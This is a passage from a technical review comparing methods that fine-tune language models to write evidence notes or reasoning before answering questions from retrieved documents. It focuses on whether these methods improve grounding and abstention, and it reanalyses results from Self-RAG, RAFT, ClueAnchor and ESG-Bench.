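Writing the steps also takes time. Yu and colleagues' note-writing model took 12.0 seconds per question, compared with 0.6 seconds for the answer-only version. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the time rose from 0.19 to 2.19 seconds on questions with short answers, but only from 1.92 to 2.32 seconds on questions that needed long answers anyway.

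### Notes and labels

The main designs from 2023 to 2025 differ most in how they treat missing evidence. The table includes two designs not yet described, *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and *ClueAnchor* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| Design | Steps | Source of traces | Does it train abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Note | A note on each document, then the answer | GPT-4 | Partly: "unknown" if the documents are irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer |
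| Self-RAG | Labels for whether to search, relevance, support and usefulness, placed around the answer text | A smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels | No: it can label a passage irrelevant and still answer |
| RAFT | Reasoning with exact quotations, then the answer | GPT-4, given the correct answer | No: it trains the full answer even when the key document is missing |
| Self-reasoning | Relevance, quoted evidence, analysis, then the answer | GPT-4, with filtering | Only in fact-checking |
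| ClueAnchor | Free-form reasoning, sometimes guided by a clue, then the answer | The model itself | No |

Chain-of-Note trained Llama 2 7B on three kinds of notes. When a document contains the answer, the model uses it. When the documents offer only background, the model combines them with knowledge from its training. When the documents are irrelevant and the model can't answer from its training, it replies "unknown". The second kind teaches the model to give answers that the documents don't support. The instruction for writing notes even directs the model to answer without the documents if none is relevant.

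Yu and colleagues compared this with a version trained on the same questions without notes. On three standard tests, the notes raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The gain was largest when every retrieved document was irrelevant, where the share rose from 39.7% to 47.7%.

This gain shows that irrelevant documents misled the model less often, but it doesn't show that the model's answers were better grounded in the documents. If the documents didn't contain the answer, they didn't support the extra correct answers.

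The abstention test used questions about news from after Llama 2's training. The notes raised the rejection rate from 6.1% to 15.0%, while exact matches fell from 15.6% to 13.7%. (The paper's text gives the rise in rejections as 10.5 points, but its results table implies 8.9.) Yu and colleagues don't separate correct abstentions from false ones, so the higher rejection rate could reflect better judgment, more caution, or both.

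Another model was trained on an equal mix of answers with and without notes. At test time, it answered directly, as fast as the answer-only model. It handled irrelevant documents slightly worse than the note-writing model but still better than the answer-only one. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the notes, even if the model doesn't write any when it answers.

Self-RAG replaces written notes with *reflection tokens*, special labels the model generates along with its text. They record whether the model should search for documents, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, and how useful the whole response is.

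Asai and colleagues collected about 47,000 labels from GPT-4 and trained a Llama 2 7B "critic" to reproduce them. The critic matched GPT-4 on 93.5% of support labels but only 80.2% of relevance labels. It then labeled about 146,000 examples for training the main model. The retrieved passages appear in the middle of the target text, so the researchers excluded them from the loss.

The relevance label comes before the sentence, but the support label comes after it. The support label therefore can't influence that sentence as the model writes it. Instead, the system writes several candidate sentences from different passages and uses the labels to choose between them. Its support score is

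> s = P(fully supported) + 0.5 × P(partially supported)

where the probabilities of the three possible support labels add up to 1. If the model gives "fully" 0.6, "partially" 0.3 and "no support" 0.1, the score is 0.75. The system adds this to weighted scores for relevance and usefulness and to the probability of the sentence itself.

The 7B model scored 54.9% on PopQA, compared with 48.7% for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers. Its citation precision on long answers was 66.9%, compared with 5.0% for the Llama 2 model. The Llama 2 model had seen no retrieved passages in training, so the gains can't be attributed to the labels alone. Asai and colleagues also trained a version with passages but no labels, and it did worse than the full method.

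Self-RAG relied on its documents. Only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. But it didn't learn to abstain. When no retrieved passage supported the answer, the training procedure picked a passage at random, labeled it accordingly, and kept the original answer as the target. Developers can use the resulting labels to warn users or set a rule that blocks unsupported sentences. Self-RAG remains a common point of comparison, and *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) uses it as a strong baseline.

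### Quoting evidence among distractors

RAFT trains models to answer questions about one known collection of documents, such as a company's files. A training example usually includes four distractor documents and a "golden" document that contains the answer. The target text contains reasoning that leads to the answer, with exact quotations from the golden document marked.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately included some examples that contain only distractors but still have the full answer as their target, so that the model would memorize facts about the collection. The best share of examples with a golden document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test. By their published formula, the distractor-only examples keep the same target text, so the model learns to "quote" a document it hasn't received. This may raise accuracy on a fixed collection, but it is the opposite of training a model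 to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the reasoning. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, repeated this comparison with traces from GPT-3.5 and added a Chinese test, DuReader. Both teams used Llama 2 7B, except that Zhao and colleagues used Qwen 1.5 7B for Chinese. The scores are percentages, and the DuReader row measures word overlap with the reference answer:

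| Study | Test | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | PubMedQA (medical research) | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| RAFT | HotpotQA | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| RAFT | Hugging Face (programming) | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| RAFT | Torch Hub (programming) | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| RAFT | TensorFlow Hub (programming) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMedQA | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | HotpotQA, golden documents only | 52.4 | 54.2 |
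| Zhao and colleagues | HotpotQA, with distractors | 28.7 | 39.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DuReader | 42.3 | 57.8 |

In Zhao and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, reasoning added only 1.8 points when the model received only golden documents, but 10.7 points when it also had to ignore distractors. The written steps therefore seem to have helped mainly with finding the evidence, at least in this experiment.

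The PubMedQA results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on questions and answers without documents, and it scored 71.7% when given documents at test time. The version trained with documents but no reasoning scored only 54.8%. Something in that training made the model worse, so the gain of almost 20 points over that version partly reflects a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller drop of the same kind, from 71.6% to 68.3%.

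On HotpotQA, the original RAFT results suggest that adding documents to the training data helped more than adding reasoning. A model fine-tuned without documents scored 4.4% when it received them at test time. Adding documents raised the score to 25.6%, and then adding reasoning raised it to 35.3%. None of these tests measured abstention.

*LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) adapts this method. It uses two distractors per question and adds general texts to the technical ones to help the model handle a wider range of material.

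*CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B to list the relevant passages, summary sentences or exact phrases before writing an answer with citations. When asked what "GPI" stands for, the model gave only the expected meaning, "general paralysis of the insane", instead of the three meanings from three passages that it gave without the list. However, quoting the evidence first doesn't always produce better citations.

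Across two datasets, all three kinds of list raised Mistral 7B's average answer quality. The effect on its citations was less consistent. When the model had to cite exact phrases, listing them first raised the citation score from 68.4 to 74.8 on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions. On QuoteSum, which has longer and more complex answers, the score fell slightly, from 83.0 to 82.2. These tests did not measure whether the model recognizes when evidence is missing.

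### Separating relevance from evidence

The self-reasoning framework, developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, is closer to the sample records above. The model first judges whether the documents are relevant and explains why. It then quotes key sentences and gives a reason for citing each, before writing an analysis and a short answer. To create examples with irrelevant documents, Xia and colleagues paired questions with documents retrieved for other questions.

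They compared a 7B version with a Llama 2 model trained on the GPT-4 examples without the traces. The traces barely changed accuracy on two tests with short answers. It went from 36.8% to 38.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 54.4% to 54.2% on PopQA. On FEVER, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.6%. The traces also improved citations in long answers, raising precision from 47.2% to 66.3%.

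Xia and colleagues then removed each step in turn from a 13B version:

| Version | Natural Questions | PopQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 41.4 | 57.3 | 83.9 |
| No relevance step | 39.9 | 54.3 | 72.2 |
| No quoted evidence | 37.2 | 53.2 | 78.4 |
| No analysis | 38.2 | 53.4 | 81.2 |

The quoted evidence mattered most on the two question-answering tests, while the relevance step mattered most on FEVER. FEVER is the only one of the three tests where "not enough information" can be a correct response, and the model gives that response as soon as it judges all the documents irrelevant. On the other two tests, the same judgment leads it to answer from memory.

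Xia and colleagues provide some of the best early evidence that a written judgment can improve abstention, but it is indirect because they report overall accuracy on FEVER, not how often the model correctly chose "not enough information". Practice with documents retrieved for another question also may not prepare a model for partial evidence, because those documents are easy to reject.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

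Imitating a stronger model's traces relies on those traces being good. ClueAnchor instead has the model answer each training question three times, once from memory, once from the documents, and once from the documents plus a clue. It then trains the model to prefer the approach that works best.

To find the clue, the model receives the correct answer and searches the documents for information that supports it, but the clue cannot restate the answer. For the town hall question, the clue might be that Document 1 identifies the building to look for. The system keeps a clue only if it leads a model to the correct answer.

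Chen and colleagues score the responses by their final answers and take the best and worst, y⁺ and y⁻. They then use *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one:

> L = −log σ(β [log (P(y⁺) / P_ref(y⁺)) − log (P(y⁻) / P_ref(y⁻))])

P is the probability that the model gives a response, P_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the two models start out identical, the initial loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With an illustrative β of 0.1, doubling the probability of the better response and halving that of the worse one would lower the loss to about 0.63. Both probabilities are conditional on the question and documents but not the clue, so the model has to learn to find the useful evidence itself.

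Averaged over ten tests, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46.7% to 58.4% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 45.5% to 54.4%. Two methods that trained the models directly on answers or reasoning traces did worse. RA-DIT, which uses answers, reached 52.1% with Llama and 49.0% with Qwen. RADCoT, which imitates a stronger model's reasoning, reached 46.4% and 46.7%, about the same as no training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the imitated reasoning, but RADCoT was originally a method for improving search queries, so it may not be a fair test of fine-tuning on traces.

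Removing the clue-guided responses lowered average accuracy by only about 0.7 points in both models. Giving the model the correct answer instead of the clue resulted in lower accuracy than leaving those responses out, by 1.4 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. This supports the worry that traces written backward from a known answer can be poor training material, although *InstructRAG* got slightly better results with the answer than without it.

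ClueAnchor uses only an outcome reward, unlike more recent methods that add step rewards. When only the response from memory is right, training favors it even though it ignored the documents. Chen and colleagues want this flexibility because it lets the model handle retrieval failures, but in document-grounded question answering, training this way rewards unsupported answers.

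## Does training on four evidence steps beat training on answers across Llama, Gemma and Mistral?

In the ESG-Bench experiment, training on four evidence steps beat training on answers alone in all nine comparisons. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one model from each family on three datasets, and the models trained to write the four steps before answering got 2.8 to 28.7 percentage points more questions right. The largest margins partly reflect a weak baseline, because answer-only fine-tuning made Gemma much worse. The experiment also can't isolate what the evidence steps contributed.

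### From 94 reports to a test set

Corporate sustainability reports describe a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, often over hundreds of pages. Sun and colleagues collected 94 reports published from 2020 to 2024 and compiled 270 questions from research papers, industry questionnaires and ChatGPT. GPT-4o used a report to answer each question and cited a page.

Two annotators then checked each answer against the report, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators were PhD-level students in economics, sustainability or related fields. They judged 46.7% of the answers correct, 34.8% incomplete and 15.6% hallucinated. In the remaining 3.0%, GPT-4o had replied "Not provided" although the report contained an answer. The annotators wrote a corrected answer to replace each faulty one.

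Sun and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 68.9%, 73.3% and 86.7% for three groups of annotators. These figures may instead be raw agreement rates. Splitting the 270 questions evenly would give each group 90 answers, and matching labels on 62, 66 and 78 of them would produce these percentages. If these are raw rates, the annotators in one group initially disagreed on almost a third of the answers.

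A second version of the dataset, meant for training and testing, has 1,358 correct and 25,516 hallucinated responses, each with a passage and a question, or about 100 examples for each of the 270 questions. Sun and colleagues' code repository includes a single-page version of the data, so most of these examples probably pair a question with one page of a report. If so, many of the unanswerable examples use a page about an unrelated topic, which is easy to reject.

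The experiments used only 3,107 ESG examples, 2,807 for training and 300 for testing, and no report appeared in both sets. Sun and colleagues give the balance of answerable and unanswerable questions for the test set but not for the training set, where it could affect how readily a model abstains.

### Two steps and four steps

Both templates end with a judgment and an answer. The longer one adds two steps before them:

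| Wording of the step | Two-step | Four-step | Field to fill in | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Identify the key topic or entity mentioned in the question" | No | Yes | Topic | GPT-4o |
| "Search the report for sentences or paragraphs relevant to that topic" | No | Yes | Report summary | Not stated |
| "Determine if the report provides an answer to the question" | Yes | Yes | Answerable or not | Human annotators |
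| "Based on your reasoning, the correct answer should be" | Yes | Yes | Answer, or "Not provided" | Human annotators |

If the question is when the Harrow Street library will reopen, a two-step target would state that the notice doesn't contain the answer and then give "Not provided". A four-step target would first name the topic (the library's reopening) and summarize the relevant text: the library closed on 3 March, and its children's books can be borrowed from the town hall until it reopens.

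In the "search" step, the model must pick out the relevant part of a passage already in its prompt. The name is slightly misleading, since the model doesn't look through a collection of files or request more pages. Passages in the dataset average 2,604 tokens, although the longest has 46,562. The model must give a summary rather than an exact quotation, so a program can't check its output by looking for the same words in the passage.

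It is unclear how much of the training text people wrote. Sun and colleagues describe the traces as human reasoning, but they also say they generated the trace data with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token. So a model probably wrote at least some of the summaries. GPT-4o also judged whether answers were supported, and Sun and colleagues describe these yes-or-no judgments as a training signal. The judgments agreed with the human labels in 80.4% of cases, so if they served as labels for some examples, about one in five of those labels could have been wrong.

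### The models and the other two datasets

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, both untuned and after each of three kinds of fine-tuning (answer-only, two-step and four-step). All the fine-tuned versions were trained for 20 passes through their data, with batches of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.00002. On ESG-Bench, this comes to about 1,760 updates.

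| Dataset | Training examples | Test: answerable | Test: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG-Bench | 2,807 | 142 | 158 |
| HaluEval | 16,000 | 196 | 204 |
| BioASQ | 6,040 | 198 | 202 |

The labels "answerable" and "unanswerable" fit the last two datasets less well. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* by taking questions and passages from HotpotQA and having ChatGPT write a plausible wrong answer to go with each correct one. In one example, the passage says that US Highway 60 is also known as the Midland Trail, and the wrong answer names US Highway 70. The original task is to take one of the two answers and judge whether it is a hallucination.

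A passage like this answers its question, and only the proposed answer lacks support. Rejecting "Highway 70" is different from noticing that a library notice gives no reopening date. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they adapted HaluEval, but the scoring they describe resembles statement-checking on all three datasets. On answerable items, the model should identify whether the passage supports a given statement, and on unanswerable items the passage can't verify the statement. The accuracy figures may therefore reflect how well the model recognizes support more than how well it composes an answer from a long document.

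The adapted HaluEval also looks easier than the original. ChatGPT judged 62.6% of the original question-answering items correctly on its own and 76.8% with retrieved facts. Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, scored 90.0% on the adapted version before any fine-tuning.

BioASQ is a collection of biomedical questions written by experts. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) says the experts searched for articles that answered each question and discarded any question for which they couldn't find an adequate answer. The unanswerable items must therefore have come from somewhere else. An obvious way to make them would be to pair a question with passages collected for another one, which would make the missing evidence easy to spot. The untuned models' results fit this explanation, since Gemma got 200 of the 202 unanswerable items right and Mistral got 197.

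### The results

These are the percentages of test questions that each version got right:

| Dataset | Model | Untuned | Answer-only | Two-step | Four-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESG-Bench | Llama 3B | 76.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| ESG-Bench | Gemma 2B | 71.0 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 92.0 |
| ESG-Bench | Mistral 7B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| HaluEval | Llama 3B | 71.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| HaluEval | Gemma 2B | 90.0 | 67.0 | 69.3 | 94.0 |
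| HaluEval | Mistral 7B | 85.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3B | 82.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 94.5 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 2B | 89.8 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 99.5 |
| BioASQ | Mistral 7B | 93.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

The percentages in this table are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong responses, because some of the published percentages are wrong. The paper reports 82.67% for two-step Llama on HaluEval, but the counts show 178 of 196 answerable questions and 136 of 204 unanswerable ones right, or 78.5% overall. It also reports 92.52% for four-step Llama on the answerable ESG questions, but the count is 131 of 142, or 92.25%. For two of Llama's BioASQ results, the counts and percentages differ by one question.

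The published F1 scores have a bigger problem and are best ignored. Gemma's four-step version got 398 of 400 BioASQ questions right, which would give an F1 of about 99.5% whether abstaining or answering is the positive class, but the paper reports 82.97%. Only one of the 36 published scores, 83.29% for the untuned Llama on BioASQ, matches a refusal F1 calculated from the counts. That score is also the highest in the table, even though the model was wrong on 71 questions.

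The paper describes its published percentages as balanced accuracy, but they are overall accuracy. This hardly matters, because the test sets are almost evenly split and the two measures never differ by more than one percentage point.

### What the two extra steps added

Two-step training gave much less consistent results than four-step training. It beat answer-only training in seven of nine comparisons and tied in the other two, but in three of the nine the model did worse than before fine-tuning. The largest drop was Gemma's, from 90.0% to 69.3% on HaluEval.

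On BioASQ, two-step Llama tied with the answer-only version overall because it got 41 more unanswerable questions right and 41 fewer answerable ones. It recognized every unanswerable question but got only 62.1% of the answerable ones right.

On average, the two-step versions scored 3.8 points higher than the answer-only versions, and the four-step versions scored another 9.9 points higher, so most of the gain came with the topic and summary steps. The final answer already shows whether the model judged the question answerable, so stating that judgment one line earlier adds little information. In the four-step template, the model can base that judgment on the relevant text it has just written.

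This fits the results of Xia and colleagues, whose model got worse when they removed either the relevance step or the quoted evidence. But Sun and colleagues changed several things at once, since the four-step targets are also longer than the two-step ones and contain text from GPT-4o. Testing the topic and the summary separately would help to show which addition mattered.

### Fewer unsupported answers, or more correct ones?

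On ESG-Bench, the accuracy on each kind of question was as follows (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Questions | Untuned | Answer-only | Two-step | Four-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Answerable | 67.6 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3B | Unanswerable | 83.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Answerable | 58.5 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Unanswerable | 82.3 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 93.0 |
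| Mistral 7B | Answerable | 77.5 | 61.3 | 71.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Unanswerable | 83.5 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Answer-only training had already taught Llama and Mistral to abstain. Llama's errors on the 158 unanswerable questions fell from 26 to 1, and Mistral's from 26 to 5. With four-step training, Llama made 1 error and Mistral made 3. The written steps therefore barely reduced unsupported answers further in these two models on ESG-Bench. They helped with answerable questions, where Llama got 16 more right and Mistral 28 more.

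HaluEval shows the opposite pattern. Across the three models, the four-step versions got 153 more questions right than the answer-only versions, and 141 of those were unanswerable. Gemma accounts for 104 of the 141.

The strongest evidence for four-step training is that, in all nine combinations, the four-step model did better than the untuned model on answerable questions and at least as well on unanswerable ones. On ESG-Bench, answer-only training improved Mistral on unanswerable questions, but it got 23 fewer answerable ones right than the untuned model. Thakur and colleagues found similar over-caution in models trained with Trust-Align. Four-step training kept Mistral's improvement on unanswerable questions, and it got 5 more answerable ones right than the untuned model.

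The counts don't show how many of the remaining errors on answerable questions, such as Mistral's 27 after four-step training, were false abstentions.

### A weak baseline

Answer-only training left the model worse than no training in five of the nine combinations. Two of these drops are tiny (2 questions for Mistral on ESG-Bench and 4 for Llama on BioASQ). The other three, all for Gemma, are 7.7, 23.0 and 15.3 points.

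Comparing four-step training only with answer-only training inflates the benefit of the steps when answer-only training makes a model worse. On HaluEval, four-step Gemma scored 27 points above the answer-only version but only 4 points above the untuned one. Across all nine combinations, four-step training beat answer-only training by an average of 13.7 points. The average gain is 8.4 points when four-step training is compared with the better of the untuned and answer-only models. That is still substantial, and it is a more realistic estimate of what a developer would gain, since a developer would not deploy a fine-tuned model that did worse than the original.

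The training schedule may have contributed to Gemma's drop in accuracy, since twenty passes over a few thousand examples is a lot. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on 5,000 examples began to overfit after about two passes, as measured by their loss on held-out examples. However, their task scores held up, so a rising loss doesn't prove that overfitting lowered Gemma's accuracy.

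Repetition may also suit reasoning traces better than bare answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for many passes on a small set of long reasoning traces worked better than using the same number of updates on a larger set. The ESG-Bench traces follow a short template, so this result may not carry over. Still, the same schedule may not suit both methods, and using held-out data to choose the number of passes for each would have made the comparison fairer.

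The training examples may have differed too. Sun and colleagues say they trained the reasoning versions on a "curated subset" of the question-answer pairs. If the answer-only versions used the full set, better examples could account for some of the gain. Other experiments avoid this problem by training both versions on the same examples.

### The missing comparisons

Even with a stronger baseline, the experiment would only show that the four-step targets work better than bare answers, not that the particular steps are the reason. Any extra text before the answer might help, because the model does more computation before answering. A control for this would use targets of the same length with irrelevant or repetitive text in place of the evidence.

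Experiments on mathematics suggest that length alone doesn't make reasoning more accurate. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same questions repeatedly, then compared short and long responses that followed the same plan. For 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer responses were no more accurate on a set of competition problems (a difference of −0.5 points). Where longer responses did help, the benefit came from text that checked the work. In a separate experiment, wordier reasoning helped modestly, but filler of the same length didn't. Wang and Reid studied models that were already trained, mostly on arithmetic and mathematics problems, and fine-tuning on document questions could work differently.

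Another useful control would have GPT-4o write free-form traces. Sun and colleagues credit their structured, task-specific template, but they didn't compare the two. A fixed structure isn't always an advantage. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using several kinds of trace. Traces that a program had assembled and could verify as correct led to the lowest accuracy. Free-form traces from DeepSeek's R1 model gave the best results for all but one model.

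Free-form reasoning doesn't always help either. When Li, Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write out its reasoning before judging HaluEval answers, its accuracy on question answering fell from 62.6% to 59.6%. They didn't fine-tune the model, so the result doesn't show what training on free-form traces would do.

### How much could be chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two models. If they get proportions p₁ and p₂ of n questions right, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

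> (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For Gemma on ESG-Bench, p₁ is 0.920, p₂ is 0.633 and n is 300, so the gap between four-step and answer-only training is 28.7 percentage points, with an interval from 22.4 to 34.9. For Mistral on BioASQ, the gap is 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. Gemma's gap is far larger than the choice of test questions could explain, but Mistral's interval only just excludes zero.

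These intervals are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this kind of formula tends to understate uncertainty on small tests. It recommends alternatives such as Wilson intervals, which are more reliable when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Building the Mistral interval from Wilson intervals changes it only slightly, to 0.3–5.4 points.

Both versions of a model answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably narrow the intervals, but that requires the individual results. However, several ESG questions can come from one report, and a model that misreads the report may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Tripling the width of the Gemma interval would make it roughly 10–47 points, which still excludes zero. The same adjustment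 would leave Llama's 5.3-point gap on ESG-Bench indistinguishable from no difference.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues report one result for each version, but training again with a different random seed, which changes things such as the order of the examples, could give a different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one Qwen fine-tuning setup that differed only in their seed. Two scored about 76%, and the third scored 68.7%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) across five seeds on one language task. Variation of this size could erase or reverse several of the smaller gaps in the ESG-Bench experiment.

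Seed luck is less likely to explain why four-step training won all nine comparisons. Each comparison used separately trained models, and seed luck should favor answer-only training about as often as four-step training. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, four-step training would win all nine about once in 512 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share base models, test questions and settings, but nine wins out of nine is much better evidence than any one of the small gaps.

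### Three fields, but no test of transfer

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each dataset's training set and tested it on questions from the same dataset. The method worked in three settings, but each time the model had trained on thousands of similar examples. They state in their abstract that the gains "transfer" to question-answering benchmarks outside the ESG domain, but these results don't show that training a model on sustainability reports makes it more reliable on biomedical questions.

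Testing the ESG-trained models on BioASQ, without further training, would show whether they had learned to check evidence in general or had learned only the patterns of one dataset. This matters to a developer who has no labeled examples for the documents a system will use.

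## How much of the gain comes from the written steps themselves?

Answer-only fine-tuning can produce most of the improvement in abstention, as long as the training data includes abstentions. Mishra and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on largely the same examples with and without an evidence trace. With a short prompt, the answer-only versions achieved about 84% of the total gain in refusal F1. Adding the trace produced the rest, mainly by reducing false abstentions. This comparison is more informative than ESG-Bench's, in which answer-only training often made the models worse.

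### Three stages for documents that disagree

Mishra and colleagues work with search results that may contradict each other, be out of date, or cover only part of a question. The November 2026 version of their paper uses 862 examples for training and 81 for validation, then tests the models on 736 new questions. (An earlier version reported perfect refusal F1, but its test set had only eight unanswerable questions.) The trace has three stages:

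1. The model labels each document "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant", writes down its key fact, and rates the source as high or low quality.
2. It assigns the whole set one of five labels: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information, or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or a fixed sentence declining to answer.

Here is an invented example, for the question "On what date will the Harrow Street library reopen?"

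| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Document 1 (council website, March 2025) | The Harrow Street library will reopen on 1 September 2025. |
| Document 2 (council website, August 2025) | Repairs are running late. The library will now reopen on 6 October 2025. |
| Document 3 (swimming club blog) | Swimming lessons on Harrow Street start at nine on Saturdays. |
| Stage 1 | Document 1 supports an answer: 1 September 2025. High-quality source. Document 2 supports an answer: 6 October 2025. High-quality source. Document 3 is irrelevant. Low-quality source. |
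| Stage 2 | Outdated information. The August notice replaces the date in the March notice. |
| Stage 3 | The library will reopen on 6 October 2025 (Document 2). An earlier notice gave 1 September (Document 1). |

Suppose the search had instead found only the original closure notice. The right label would be "partially supports", because the notice is about the right library but lacks the date. The model would then have to decide whether this partial evidence is enough to answer the question. It isn't, so the model should abstain.

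The middle label is meant to prevent false abstentions. Mishra and colleagues argue that if the only labels were "useful" and "useless", a model would decline to answer whenever no single document settled the question. But some questions, like the earlier one about the year the town hall opened, need two documents that each supply half of the answer.

A panel of language models labeled the documents by weighted vote. Three human reviewers checked 100 question-and-document pairs and agreed with the panel on 92% of them. The researchers then trained low-rank adapters on four models with the ordinary next-token loss. In some training examples the target output was the full trace and answer, while in others it was only the document verdicts, the conflict type or the final response.

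They also varied the prompt. The longest version, at 1,965 words, spells out the stages, the labels and dozens of rules. A 195-word version summarizes them. The shortest, at 40 words, only tells the model to answer from the documents and to abstain if they lack necessary information. It doesn't mention the trace, citations or the fixed sentence for declining.

### What the scores measure

Mishra and colleagues call their set of measures CATS, for Conflict-Aware Trust Score. It has four parts, one of which is refusal F1.

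*Factual grounding* measures whether the documents a response cites support its claims. A program extracts up to eight claims, and each earns credit only if the response cites a relevant document that backs it. A response with four claims, three of them properly cited, scores 0.75. The same response without citations scores 0, and so does a false abstention.

Three language models, with 6, 3 and 2 votes, judge whether a document supports a claim. A document counts only if at least two judges accept it and together hold more than half of the 11 votes, so the judge with 6 votes must always be one of them. Human reviewers agreed with these judgments on 89.9% of claims. The judges are instructed to lean toward accepting a document when in doubt, which makes the scores generous.

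*Single-truth recall* measures whether the model states the reference answer as its own conclusion. It covers the 487 answerable questions that have one correct conclusion and a reference answer. The documents don't have to support the answer, so an answer from memory can count.

The fourth part, *behaviour adherence*, measures whether the response handles the conflict appropriately, for example by presenting both sides of a real disagreement. Trace training raised this score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But the judges disagreed with human reviewers 25.5% of the time, and every change in score was smaller than that, so Mishra and colleagues draw conclusions only from the consistent direction of the changes.

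### Before and after trace training

| Model | Version | Refusal F1, long prompt | Refusal F1, short prompt | Grounding, long prompt | Grounding, short prompt | Recall, long prompt | Recall, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Untuned | 0.429 | 0.031 | 0.617 | 0.031 | 0.561 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trace | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Untuned | 0.367 | 0.015 | 0.851 | 0.108 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
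| Qwen2.5 32B | Trace | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untuned | 0.255 | 0.015 | 0.705 | 0.074 | 0.634 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trace | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0.714 |
| Mistral 7B | Untuned | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.624 | 0.079 | 0.563 | 0.700 |
| Mistral 7B | Trace | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.644 | 0.627 |

Across all three prompts, every trace-tuned model scored at least 0.826 on refusal F1, while the highest score for an untuned model was 0.429. The trace-tuned models also did about as well with 40 words of instruction as with 1,965. This is not very surprising, because the training data included all three prompts, so the models had been trained to produce a full trace in response to the short one. A prompt that was not in the training data would be a harder test.

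The published scores are detailed enough to recover the number of each kind of error. This table compares the untuned models at their best with the long prompt (except Qwen2.5 32B, which did slightly better with the medium one) and the trace-tuned models with the short prompt:

| Model | Untuned: unsupported answers (of 128) | Untuned: false abstentions (of 608) | Trace: unsupported answers (of 128) | Trace: false abstentions (of 608) |
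|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 169 | 13 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 77 | 1 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 17 | 0 | 49 |

Qwen 7B had the best refusal F1 of the untuned models, but it declined 28% of answerable questions. Trace training reduced both unsupported answers and false abstentions in Qwen 7B and Llama. In Qwen 32B and Mistral, it nearly eliminated unsupported answers but increased false abstentions. After trace training, Llama and Qwen 7B declined about 3% of answerable questions, Qwen 32B declined 4% and Mistral declined 8%.

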